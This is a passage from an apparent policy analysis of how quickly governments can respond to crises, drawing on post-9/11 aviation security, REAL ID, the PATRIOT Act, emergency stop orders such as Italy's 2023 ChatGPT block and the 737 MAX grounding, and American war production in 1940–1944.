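Hiring on this scale was possible because airports already had checkpoints and X-ray machines, and the law required only about 100 hours of training for each screener. Recruits in hundreds of airports could train at the same time, so Congress could speed up the process by spending more. If screeners had needed two years of training, the deadline would have been impossible to meet however much Congress spent.

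The hurry was expensive. The Transportation Department Inspector General's *Key Challenges Facing the Transportation Security Administration* warned in 2002 that the agency needed better cost controls. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the main recruiting contract, with NCS Pearson, had grown from $104 million to $741 million in less than a year. One reason was that the TSA decided to assess applicants at temporary sites, many in hotels, instead of at the company's existing offices.

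Quality suffered as well. The agency put many screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and by June 2003 it had dismissed about 1,200 people it found unsuitable. CNN (2002) reported that two people slipped past security in Miami days before the November deadline, and that officials evacuated 2,000 others. One lapse does not prove that federal screeners were worse than private ones, but headcount alone was a poor measure of safety.

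### Machines for the checked bags

The baggage deadline was harder to meet because it depended on equipment. An explosive detection system scans a bag much as a hospital scanner images a body, and the early models were about the size of a van. A trace machine is smaller, but an employee has to wipe each bag with a swab, which the machine then tests for explosive residue. The TSA planned to use about 1,100 of the large scanners and 6,000 trace machines. By June 12, 2002, with just over half a year left, GAO counted 200 of each in use, at 56 of 429 commercial airports.

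Several steps had to succeed in order. Only two companies, InVision and L-3, made certified scanners. Airports then had to find room for the machines, strengthen floors and rebuild conveyor belts, and many did not know who would pay. The TSA also needed staff to run and maintain the equipment, but hiring more screeners could not speed up manufacturing or construction. GAO doubted that the agency would manage all this by December.

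In July a House committee voted to delay the baggage deadline by a year. The TSA's head, James Loy, opposed a general delay, although he expected 30 to 35 airports to miss the deadline. He preferred to give those airports individual extensions and use hand searches and bomb-sniffing dogs in the meantime, as Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002) reported. Congress did roughly this in November, when the law creating the Department of Homeland Security let the TSA grant extensions to airports that could not install the machines in time.

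On December 30 the TSA announced that it would meet the deadline. FlightGlobal reported that several airports still relied on rudimentary methods because installing the large scanners had caused enormous logistical problems. Both accounts were accurate, because the agency had arranged some kind of check for every bag but had not put explosives machines in every airport by the original legal deadline. The screening force was in place 14 months after the attacks, while the baggage system was still incomplete after nearly 16.

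The substitutes were still useful. From January 2002, airlines already had to check bags by whatever means they had, such as confirming that each bag's owner had boarded the plane. Matching bags to passengers does not stop a suicide bomber, but airlines could do it immediately. When a full response cannot be ready in time, simple partial measures can reduce the danger while the work continues.

### Twenty years to enforce REAL ID

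All but one of the September 11 hijackers had obtained some form of American identification, in some cases by fraud. In 2004 the national commission on the attacks recommended federal standards for identity documents. Congress passed the REAL ID Act in May 2005 as part of a bill that few members wanted to vote against, since it also funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The act required states to check applicants' documents with the offices that had issued them, store digital copies and share driver records with other states. After three years, federal officials were to refuse licences that did not meet the standard, including at airport checkpoints.

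Enforcement of the REAL ID Act at airports began on May 7, 2025, nearly 20 years after Bush signed it. Even then, travellers without a compliant card could usually fly after extra checks.

The law depended on the states, which issue driving licences. Their motor vehicle offices used different computer systems, many of them old, and some of the databases needed for checking documents did not yet exist nationally. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish its final rule until January 2008, four months before the original deadline. The department could not expect states to meet the exact requirements so soon after learning them.

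Cost made states less willing to comply. In 2006 their national associations estimated that it would cost them $11 billion over five years. The department later reduced its own ten-year estimate of the cost to everyone affected from $23.1 billion to $9.9 billion, partly by giving states and drivers more time. By 2011 it had given states only about $260 million in grants.

Many legislators also objected on principle. In January 2007 Maine's legislature refused to take part, and more than a dozen states passed laws against complying. Civil liberties groups feared a national identity card, and other critics disliked a federal order that the states had to pay for. The government could punish a state only by turning its residents away at airports, and this threat became less believable each time the department postponed enforcement.

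All 50 states were issuing compliant cards by 2020, but people still had to bring their documents to an office and apply. The pandemic closed many of those offices, and the department moved the airport deadline from October 2020 to 2021, then 2023 and finally 2025. In January 2024 only about 56 percent of licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard. Like the mortgage relief of 2009, REAL ID required separate work on millions of cases, and by then the urgency of 2001 had long passed.

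The federal government could have shortened these delays by paying more of the cost, writing the rule sooner or keeping to a deadline. The work therefore did not have to take twenty years, but it shows how long a measure can be delayed when other governments have to carry it out and do not want to.

### Whether the fast law was a poor law

Critics of the PATRIOT Act complained that few legislators knew what they were voting for. Most House Democrats did not receive a copy until shortly before the vote, according to History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005). Attorney General Ashcroft spent an hour and 45 minutes with Senator Leahy's committee, which had not received his written answers to its remaining questions when the Senate took its final vote.

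Some of the drafting was careless. Swire points out that section 209 is titled "Seizure of Voice Mail Messages Pursuant to Warrants", although its text covers all stored telephone communications and often lets police obtain them without a warrant. There had been time to consider the change, which White House officials debated in 2000, but Congress adopted it without that earlier debate.

Ashcroft's first draft of the Patriot Act was much worse than the law Congress passed. It listed more than 40 crimes as federal terrorism offences, whatever the circumstances, with penalties of up to life in prison. Leahy observed that a teenager who recklessly caused damage by spamming NASA's website would have committed a terrorism offence. Congress cut the list and limited the penalties in the five weeks after Ashcroft's proposal. It also required prosecutors to tell a court when they shared grand jury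 evidence, and let people sue the government over leaked surveillance. Ashcroft had wanted the bill passed within a week, which would have left little time for these changes.

Congress also put an expiry date of December 31, 2005, on 16 of the surveillance sections. Bush's officials had wanted no time limit, while Leahy and Richard Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, wanted two years. They settled on four. Swire credits the expiry date with forcing the Justice Department to return to Congress and explain how it used its powers. The department told Congress that the criticisms were misguided and that it was vital to make all 16 sections permanent. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, which suggests that legislators with more time found most of the hurried text at least acceptable.

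Of the other two sections, section 206 allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from one device to another in intelligence cases, and section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing", such as business records. In 2013 the public learned that the government had used section 215 to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015. The same year, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the agents interviewed could not name a major case development that came from section 215 records, though they found the records useful for leads and corroboration. Both sections expired on March 15, 2020 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The two chambers had failed to agree on a renewal, so the expiry does not clearly show that the powers were useless.

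The inspector general's most damaging findings about the act concerned national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge's approval. The PATRIOT Act made them easier to issue, and the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 47,000 in 2005. In 2007 the inspector general reviewed 77 case files and found possible violations in 17 of them that the FBI had not reported. Congress had put no expiry date on this power, so the FBI did not have to justify renewing it in 2005.

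A 2003 inspector general's report, mentioned in The Christian Science Monitor's *From boat person to terror war point man*, criticised the detention of 762 foreigners after the attacks. Officials had held them under existing immigration law, so the report provides little evidence about the quality of the new act, though critics of the act often cite it too.

Congress had good reason to hurry in autumn 2001. Nobody knew whether the hijackers had accomplices who were planning more attacks, and the anthrax letters seemed to confirm the fear. Leahy voted for the bill despite disliking parts of it and rejecting the claim that such powers could have prevented September 11. The danger justified passing a law within weeks but not making hastily written powers permanent, and Congress could have put an expiry date on every new power without delaying the bill.

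## Emergency orders to stop: aircraft, reactors and ChatGPT in Italy

On September 11, 2001, an official ordered every aircraft to land, and air traffic controllers cleared the sky over the United States about two and a half hours later. But the government took 14 months to put federal screeners in the airports.

A stop order like this one is faster than a capacity-building response mainly because it has almost no building stage, with no machine to design, factory to find or recruits to train. Rollout is also short, because everyone who receives the order can obey at once without waiting for a supplier. Officials can decide on weaker evidence than they would want before paying for a new system, because they can make the order temporary and withdraw it if they turn out to be wrong. Lifting the order is often slower, because someone may first have to find the fault, repair it and convince the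 authorities that the repair works.

Orders to stop work best when the government already has the legal power, knows who must stop, asks for nothing more than stopping, and can easily check that it has happened. Stopping safely can still take equipment and staff. A pilot needs a runway to land on, and a country that switches off a reactor needs another source of electricity.

### Clearing the sky on September 11

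The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights in steps. The second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at about 9:03 a.m. According to the FAA's chronology, its Boston control centre halted departures in its region a minute later, and by 9:08 the agency had banned takeoffs nationwide for flights to or through New York's airspace. A manager at the FAA's Command Center then asked headquarters whether to stop all departures in the country. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* recounts that executives were still discussing this when the Command Center gave the order itself at 9:25. At 9:42, after television reports that a plane had struck the Pentagon, the Command Center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

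About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. According to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), a history from the US National Archives, commercial and private flights ended at 12:16 p.m. But the trade magazine AIN (2007) cited field observations of landings as late as 2:07 p.m., in a report written soon after the attacks and later posted online.

A written plan probably did not make the closure fast. The FAA had drawn one up with the military in 1971, but AIN found that the officials in charge were probably unaware of it and improvised. They did have enough runways, and controllers in radio contact with pilots who were used to following instructions.

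The hijackers of United Airlines Flight 93 ignored the order to land. They flew towards Washington until the plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 as passengers fought back. A stop order restrains only people who are willing to obey it or afraid to disobey, although a plane still flying is easier to find once the others have landed.

Reopening took longer because each airport had to confirm that it had met new security requirements before flights could resume. According to AIN's day-by-day account, the first list of approved airports, on September 13, had 52 entries and grew to at least 200 within three hours. By 4:30 that afternoon, 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. Officials allowed private flying the same morning, then withdrew permission almost immediately because the FBI and CIA were worried. Many FAA employees worked 14 to 16 hours a day for the next 45 days, partly on new security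 rules and plans for reopening.

Officials kept the last restrictions because they feared an air attack on the capital, and no test could show them that the danger had passed. Little of the delay was due to unfinished work. Reagan National Airport, across the river from Washington, stayed shut until October 4, FlightGlobal reported. Three small Maryland airports near the capital remained closed to most private flying until February 2002, according to Chan's *Restrictions and Regulations*, a paper from the FAA's history office. Private aircraft returned to Reagan National only in October 2005, with a limit of 48 a day and an armed guard on each flight.

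### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Within three days, more than 40 countries had banned the aircraft, including every European Union member, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The United States followed on March 13.

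The American order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is less than two pages long. The law behind it lets the head of the agency issue orders that take effect immediately in a safety emergency. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, except that airlines could move empty planes to storage with a special permit. A carrier that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate, and it would have struggled to hide a passenger jet from air traffic controllers.

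The FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020. The 20-month grounding was the longest of any jetliner in US history, according to Levin (2020), *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*.

Before both crashes, an automatic flight-control system had pushed the plane's nose down. Reviews of the accidents identified seven safety issues, and Boeing redesigned the software to use the plane's two flight control computers at the same time. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates the work that followed:

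| Work | Date |
|---|---|
| First round of tests of how the new design handled failures | Finished November 2019 |
| Workload tests with crews from four airlines | December 2019 |
| Certification flights | Week of June 29, 2020 |
| Final evaluation of failures | August 13, 2020 |
| Final audit of the software's development | September 14, 2020 |
| Review of pilot training by US, Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators | Finished September 22, 2020 |
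| Boeing's final design documents | October 16, 2020 |
| Approval of the design | November 17, 2020 |

AirlineRatings' *US regulator lifts grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* reports a total of 391,000 hours of engineering and software work and 3,000 hours of flying. Airlines then had to modify each plane and retrain their pilots. Cargo Facts reported that United expected to spend more than 1,000 hours on each jet, and that Southwest planned to train all its pilots first, which would take months.

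Some of these steps overlapped, but auditors couldn't check software until programmers had written it, and instructors couldn't settle a training course while the controls might still change. The FAA had also certified the original design, so it had good reason to be thorough the second time. The process could probably have taken less than 20 months, since the pandemic left airlines with little need for extra planes in 2020 and so reduced the pressure to finish.

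### Reactors after Fukushima

On March 15, 2011, four days after the earthquake and tsunami that caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that reactors dating from 1980 or earlier would close for three months. Including one that was already out of service, this left eight reactors offline, with a combined capacity of 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011). Electricity Forum's *Germany shutting down pre-1980 reactors* reported that the government acted by decree because the operators had not agreed.

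In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order to close the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the operator a proper hearing first. By then the plant had been idle for almost two years. A government can sometimes stop an activity quickly even when its legal authority is doubtful, because companies tend to obey an order before challenging it in court.

None of the eight reactors ran again. On June 30, 2011, the German parliament passed a law that ended their operating licences and set closing dates for the other nine. Legislators could act this fast partly because they were returning to an older plan. The government and the power companies had agreed on a phase-out in 2000, and a 2002 law had limited each reactor's remaining output, based on an average life of 32 years, according to the IAEA's *Germany 2011* (2011). In 2010 legislators had extended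 the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The 2011 law cancelled that extension and restored the 2002 limits, according to BASE, Germany's nuclear safety office.

Replacing the electricity took much longer. Nuclear power then supplied nearly a fifth of Germany's electricity (Nicola, 2011, *Germany to shut down seven reactors*). Petroleum Economist (2011) expected coal and gas to fill most of the gap at first and carbon emissions to rise. Renewable sources grew from about 17 percent of electricity in 2010 to about half in 2023, though much of that growth would have happened anyway. Germany could switch off eight reactors within days because it had spare power stations and connections to its neighbours' grids. It closed the other nine in stages between 2015 and April 2023, keeping the last three running a few months past their deadline during an energy shortage.

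Japan stopped its reactors without a general order. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, which is in an area at high risk of a major earthquake. Kan had no legal power to force the company to close it, but the company complied in just over a week. Most of the country's other reactors shut down for routine inspections, and their owners could not get local consent to restart them. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle.

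Restarting them meant setting up a new regulator, writing new safety rules and, at many plants, building higher sea walls and adding backup power. Two reactors ran temporarily in 2012 and 2013, but none restarted under the new rules until August 2015. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the fifteenth to return out of 54 before the accident. The reactor had passed its main safety review eight years earlier, and much of the delay came from local opposition and the company's security failures.

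Stopping the Takahama 3 reactor took far less time than restarting it. It restarted in January 2016 after a long safety review. On March 9 a district court ordered it to stop, and its owner shut it down the next day. A higher court overturned the order a year later, and the reactor returned to service in the summer of 2017.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT ended much sooner. On March 20, 2023, a data leak exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati* (2023). On March 30 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the order took effect when OpenAI received it and that the company cut off Italian users.

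The authority used an existing power under the EU's data protection regulation to restrict processing temporarily. Its president issued the order alone, and the other members ratified it on April 8, as Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records. A critic on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the full board to meet.

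In April the authority offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met its conditions by the end of the month, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI had made small changes to its website. It had published clearer information about its use of personal data, given people a way to object to that use in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The authority allowed several more months for a proper age check, which was harder to build, and did not decide the underlying case until November 2024. If it had waited for both before lifting the block, ChatGPT would have stayed offline in Italy far longer.

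### Where a stop order fails

Most of these orders met all four conditions:

| Activity stopped | Legal power | Who had to comply | How they complied | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights over the US, 2001 | FAA control of the airspace | Pilots in radio contact | Landed and stayed down | Radar |
| US flights of the 737 MAX, 2019 | Emergency power in aviation law | A few airlines | Left the planes parked | Radar and flight plans |
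| Older German reactors, 2011 | Nuclear law, though a court later ruled against one order | Four power companies | Switched the reactors off | Electricity output |
| Hamaoka plant in Japan, 2011 | None | One company | Switched the reactors off | Electricity output |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | One company | Blocked Italian users | Trying the website |

The Hamaoka case shows that a government can sometimes get a company to stop without the legal power to order it, if the company fears for its reputation or its future dealings with officials. The other conditions are harder to replace. If thousands of people carry on an activity in private, officials do not know whom to order to stop and cannot see who has obeyed. They may still pass a ban quickly, but enforcing it requires investigators and inspections, which makes it a capacity-building response.

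Regulators may also be unable to enforce orders against foreign companies. OpenAI was American, but it wanted to keep its European customers and offered to cooperate. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the same kind of block against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could still run their own copies or use the model through another company's service.

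The developer of a closed model is much like an airline, because officials know who runs the service and can easily check whether it is still available. The US export control order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied to such a developer. Training is harder to check from outside, because a data centre running a forbidden project may look much like one serving ordinary customers.

### Costly orders and late ones

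A stop order costs a government little to issue, but it can cost other people a lot. College Park, one of the three closed Maryland airports, lost more than $15,000 a day, Chan writes. The US Department of Transportation later repaid private-aviation businesses at five Washington-area airports for their losses. On September 15, 2001, Continental Airlines announced it would cut its schedule by 20 percent and lay off as many as 12,000 people, blaming the closure of the airspace. But a few lost days can hardly explain cuts that large, and many passengers were also now afraid to fly. Boeing's share price halved between the second MAX crash and the end of the grounding, though the pandemic was partly responsible.

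People still disagree about whether Germany's order was wise. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. It also found that some of the oldest plants had little protection against an aircraft crash, which gave the government a better reason to close those first. But closing them early meant burning more coal and gas, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

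Costs like these make officials hesitate even when they have all the power they need. On March 12, 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. President Donald Trump called for an emergency order the next day, and the FAA issued one, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts. Canada had banned the plane hours earlier, according to Miller and Gillies (2019). Elwell cited new evidence from the wreckage, and the order also cited satellite data showing similarities between the two flights. The evidence was real, but it arrived just as political pressure peaked, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

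The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the delay in 2023. NBC San Diego reported that the FAA had been the last major regulator to act, which the review linked to the agency's habit of waiting for detailed data. An FAA engineer had preliminarily estimated a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed, according to Newser's *Watchdog*. Managers never reviewed the estimate, because the engineer lacked detailed flight data and did not finish it. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* stresses that the agency was waiting for better data, not overruling a recommendation from its own staff.

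If that risk was spread evenly over the 60 days, waiting three days carried about a 1.4 percent chance of another crash. The longer delay came after the first accident, when the FAA warned pilots about the fault but let the MAX keep flying. Good Morning America reported that a House committee concluded Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" in those months. The FAA had less evidence then, since a single crash could have had many causes. But it already had the emergency power it used in March 2019, 135 days after the first crash.

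## American war production, 1940–1944

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Franklin D. Roosevelt called on American industry to equip itself to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Production of munitions, including ships, aircraft and vehicles, did not peak until late 1943 and early 1944, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). The world's largest economy therefore took about three and a half years to arm fully.

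For the last two of those years, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the government had almost unlimited funds and public support. In January 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, said that the Army used to have plenty of time and no money, and now had "all the money and no time". *The Requirement*, a chapter on the Army's planning in 1941, opens with this remark.

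| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars, at 1943 costs) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 |

These figures come from the wartime production agency, as reported in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). In the monthly data, munitions output began growing almost seven times as fast in January 1942. Much of the work behind this change had started before Pearl Harbor, so the attack does not explain all of it.

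### What had begun before Pearl Harbor

A 1938 law let the US Army place small "educational orders" so that manufacturers could practise making weapons they might later have to mass-produce. In 1939 and 1940, Britain and France ordered aircraft from American companies, which paid for much of the aircraft industry's early growth. On July 19, 1940, Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which raised the authorised fleet to 35 battleships, 20 aircraft carriers and 88 cruisers. Big ships take years to build, and the carrier *Essex*, which the Navy ordered that month, entered service on the last day of 1942.

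In the second half of 1940, Congress approved $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy together spent in fiscal year 1937. Companies were still reluctant to build arms factories, because they feared owning useless plants if the war ended or never came. A law of June 1940 therefore let a federal lending agency pay for plants. Another measure let companies write off the cost of a munitions plant against tax over five years. It passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10.

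This early start explains much of the jump in munitions production in 1942. Roosevelt created the War Production Board that January to run the war economy. In March, its chief statistician, Stacy May, told colleagues that factories not yet begun would be finished too late to add much to output by December. Production nearly quadrupled that year anyway, so most of the increase must have come from plants that companies had already built, started or converted from civilian work.

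Written plans helped less than orders and factories did. Between the wars, military planners produced four versions of an industrial mobilisation plan, but their estimates of raw material needs were almost useless. They expected an army of four million to need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years of war, when the actual requirement was nearly a million tons.

The government also failed to make full use of the time before Pearl Harbor. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Roosevelt set up a series of production agencies with overlapping duties and little power to settle disputes, while manufacturers preferred to sell to civilians, who had money to spend again. Gropman concludes that the country could have produced more weapons sooner. The three and a half years are longer than the minimum possible time because they include about eighteen months when the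 government had money but could not yet ask voters and companies for large sacrifices.

### Stopping cars and starting tanks

Officials argued for months over whether to restrict car production. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the price control office, ordered future cuts because cars were using steel and other materials that arms makers needed. The Office of Production Management, which industrialists dominated, objected. In August Roosevelt gave that office control over civilian supply, and only partial cuts followed.

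The argument ended quickly after Pearl Harbor. The War Production Board stopped civilian car production in one of its first orders. The last car left the line on February 10, 1942, 65 days after the attack and less than four weeks after Roosevelt created the board. Like the stop orders for aircraft and reactors, the ban applied to a few large companies that officials could easily watch. It also freed much material, since the car industry used 80 percent of the country's rubber and 34 percent of its lead.

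Putting the idle factories to work took longer. A month after Pearl Harbor, production chief William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, was still asking car makers whether they could make machine guns or knew anyone who could. The story comes from Bruce Catton, a government publicist who disliked Knudsen's agency, but Gropman notes that all accounts agree the agency failed. The car companies eventually made 80 percent of the country's tanks and tank parts and more than half its aircraft engines.

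Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that growth in the production of ships, guns and aircraft changed suddenly after Pearl Harbor, but growth in vehicle production did not. This was because factories could build army trucks on existing civilian lines, while companies had to build or re-equip plants to make the other weapons.

The worst early shortage was of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. A factory cannot make engines without them, and a toolmaker needs skilled machinists and machine tools of its own before it can expand. American production of machine tools grew more than sixfold during the war. But some of the demand was inflated. When the Navy's aviation bureau reviewed its contracts carefully, it approved far fewer new tools, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946).

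### Bombers at Willow Run

On March 3, 1941, Ford won a $480 million contract to supply B-24 bombers, both as complete aircraft and as parts for others to assemble, Business Insider reports. Ford's production head, Charles Sorensen, had proposed building one bomber an hour on an assembly line. Ford broke ground for the factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, on April 18, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*.

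According to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, the first Ford-made B-24 came off the line within 14 months. This was quick for an enormous new factory run by a company with little recent experience building aircraft. But Ford needed almost two more years to reach the rate Sorensen had promised. In April 1944 its workers built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford took three years from groundbreaking to reach steady production of close to one bomber an hour.

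Design changes caused part of the delay. The Army issued eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, while Ford was trying to plan its parts and building, and later changes sometimes halted production. Ford had also chosen hard steel dies, the moulds that press metal sheets into shape, instead of the softer ones usual in aircraft factories. Steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, which suited a long run of identical parts, but they were expensive to replace when the Army altered a part.

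Finding workers was another problem. Ford and local officials had assumed that employees would commute from Detroit, but shortages of tyres and petrol made this difficult. The first temporary family apartments near the plant opened only in August 1943. By then, newspapers and workers were already calling the plant "Willit Run?", a nickname that *This Day In History* links to its early labour shortages.

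More workers alone would not have solved Willow Run's problems. Employment peaked at 42,506 in June 1943, but two months later the Army Air Forces were still confronting Ford over missed schedules. The plant had its best month in spring 1944, and by that June its workforce had fallen to 28,411. Ford had moved some of the work to other manufacturers, and the remaining employees had more practice and better tools.

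Building the factory before the design was settled probably meant the first bomber was finished sooner, but it led to rework later. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme of 2020, also paid to run steps in parallel that companies normally take one after another.

### Liberty ships

The most famous speed-up of the war was in building Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels based on a British design. The first, *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying in April 1941 to delivery at the end of that year. The average later fell to about 40 days. University of Houston course notes on the programme give 30 days by late 1943.

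The yards also partly predated Pearl Harbor. In autumn 1940 Britain ordered 60 cargo ships from the United States, and industrialist Henry Kaiser and his partners built a yard on San Francisco Bay to make some of them. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*, the first British ship began to take shape three months after crews started driving piles into the mud. The builders kept altering the yard as they learned how much space they needed.

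Even with this head start, deliveries were still behind schedule in April 1942 (Naval Gazing, 2021). They then rose to 57 merchant ships in May and 67 in June.

Kaiser's yards divided the work into tasks that a newcomer could learn quickly, so they did not need thousands of all-round shipbuilders. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity also describes how workers built large sections separately before joining them. This shortened the time each hull occupied a slipway, the sloping platform on which a ship is built. Long runs of one design also helped, because workers could cut many identical plates from the same template.

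Economists have long treated the Liberty ships as a classic example of learning by doing, in which workers become faster simply by repeating a job. Labour productivity rose by about 40 percent a year for three years, but the yards were also adding cranes, buildings and machinery. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of the learning effect depend heavily on whether they account for this investment, and that yards achieved part of the gain by letting quality fall. Some hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

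The best-known record is an even worse guide to how long a ship took. A Kaiser yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15 hours after laying its keel, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. That time excludes the work of preparing large sections beforehand. An average Liberty ship took 592,000 hours of labour in total, regardless of where or when people did the work.

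The compression from the first ship to the later average is about 0.17, but that figure applies to repeat production in a finished yard with a practised workforce. A government that needed ships in the summer of 1941 could not have had one built in 40 days, however much it paid.

### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, which came mainly from South-East Asia. Military vehicles and aircraft needed tyres, and the country had nowhere to grow rubber trees in quantity. Production of GR-S, the main synthetic substitute, rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center.

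People had seen the danger well before the war. In *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a study for the US Senate, Solo describes a small programme to stockpile natural rubber in 1939 but finds no sign that officials were preparing to make an adequate substitute. In August 1940 chemical, oil and rubber companies brought the government preliminary plans for synthetic rubber plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. The economist Alexander Field blames Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, for moving slowly on the available remedies, which also included stockpiling more rubber and growing guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber.

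The delay mattered because the plants did not take long to build. At Institute, West Virginia, Union Carbide began work in April 1942 on a unit to make butadiene, a main ingredient of synthetic rubber, from alcohol. It was running by January 1943, less than ten months later, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. If the government had ordered large plants in August 1940, some would probably have been working before Pearl Harbor. They might have needed changes, since companies and officials had not yet agreed on the best type of rubber for tyres.

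Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported in 1943 that a policy of accepting no more changes in technology had steadied the rubber programme the previous summer. Such a freeze risks locking in an inferior method, but it let contractors finish what they had started, an advantage Ford did not have at Willow Run.

According to the same article, the first 250,000 tons of annual rubber capacity all came from plans made before September 1942, when a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch published its famous report on the rubber crisis. That report and the government's reorganisation of the programme are commonly given the credit.

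While the plants were under construction, the government rationed petrol to discourage driving and save tyres. It eventually spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb, according to NIST, the federal standards laboratory.

The bomber, ship and rubber programmes all produced something within about a year of construction starting, but reached high output much later:

| Programme | Start of work | First output | High output |
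|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | Groundbreaking, April 1941 | Within 14 months | April 1944, after 36 months |
| Liberty ships | First keel, April 1941 | December 1941, after 8 months | Late 1943, after about 30 months |
| Synthetic rubber at Institute | Construction, April 1942 | January 1943, after 9 months (butadiene) | National output reached 670,268 tons in 1944 |

The war's famous production speeds, in the last column, show how fast people can make the thousandth copy of something. When warning comes only months ahead, the time to first output matters more, and that time shrank much less.

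### The feasibility dispute

On January 6, 1942, Roosevelt announced that the United States would build 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943, with similar increases in tanks, guns and ships. Within weeks, several economists at the War Production Board were saying this could not be done. They included Robert Nathan, who led the board's planning committee, and Simon Kuznets, one of its main analysts and a pioneer of national income statistics who later won a Nobel prize.

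They compared the cost of the whole programme with what the economy could produce. They expected national income in 1942 to be about $105 billion to $110 billion, and thought the country could devote roughly $40 billion of it to munitions and war construction. They put the limit for 1943 at about $60 billion. By the middle of March, official goals had reached $62 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943. Military spending, including soldiers' pay, was $2.5 billion a month, and Nathan calculated that it would have to reach about $10 billion a month by December to meet the 1942 goals.

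Goals that are too high can reduce output, because contractors use up steel, machine tools and building workers on factories that nobody can finish in time. Fred Searls, another member of the committee, complained that resources were going into plants that would not be ready until 1944 or 1945. The government also converted locomotive works to make tanks when it needed locomotives more. In March the committee recommended cutting the 1942 programme by about a third and suspending contracts for new factories.

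The Army did not accept this. As late as October, its supply chief, General Brehon Somervell, wanted the board to reject the economists' findings and keep them "from all thoughtful men", as his memo put it. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men* explains that Lacey took the title of his book on the dispute from this memo. By then the goal for 1943, including work left over from 1942, was $97 billion, and Kuznets proposed $75 billion. May pointed to expected shortages of 26 percent in copper and 14 percent in aluminium. On October 13 the board resolved that the programme could not be achieved and asked the military chiefs to revise it.

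The decision came almost seven months after the committee's March recommendation. Although the country was at war, the decision took longer than building the *Patrick Henry* would have taken by then, and about as long as many peacetime disputes inside a government. Urgency had made it harder for officials to admit that a goal was impossible.

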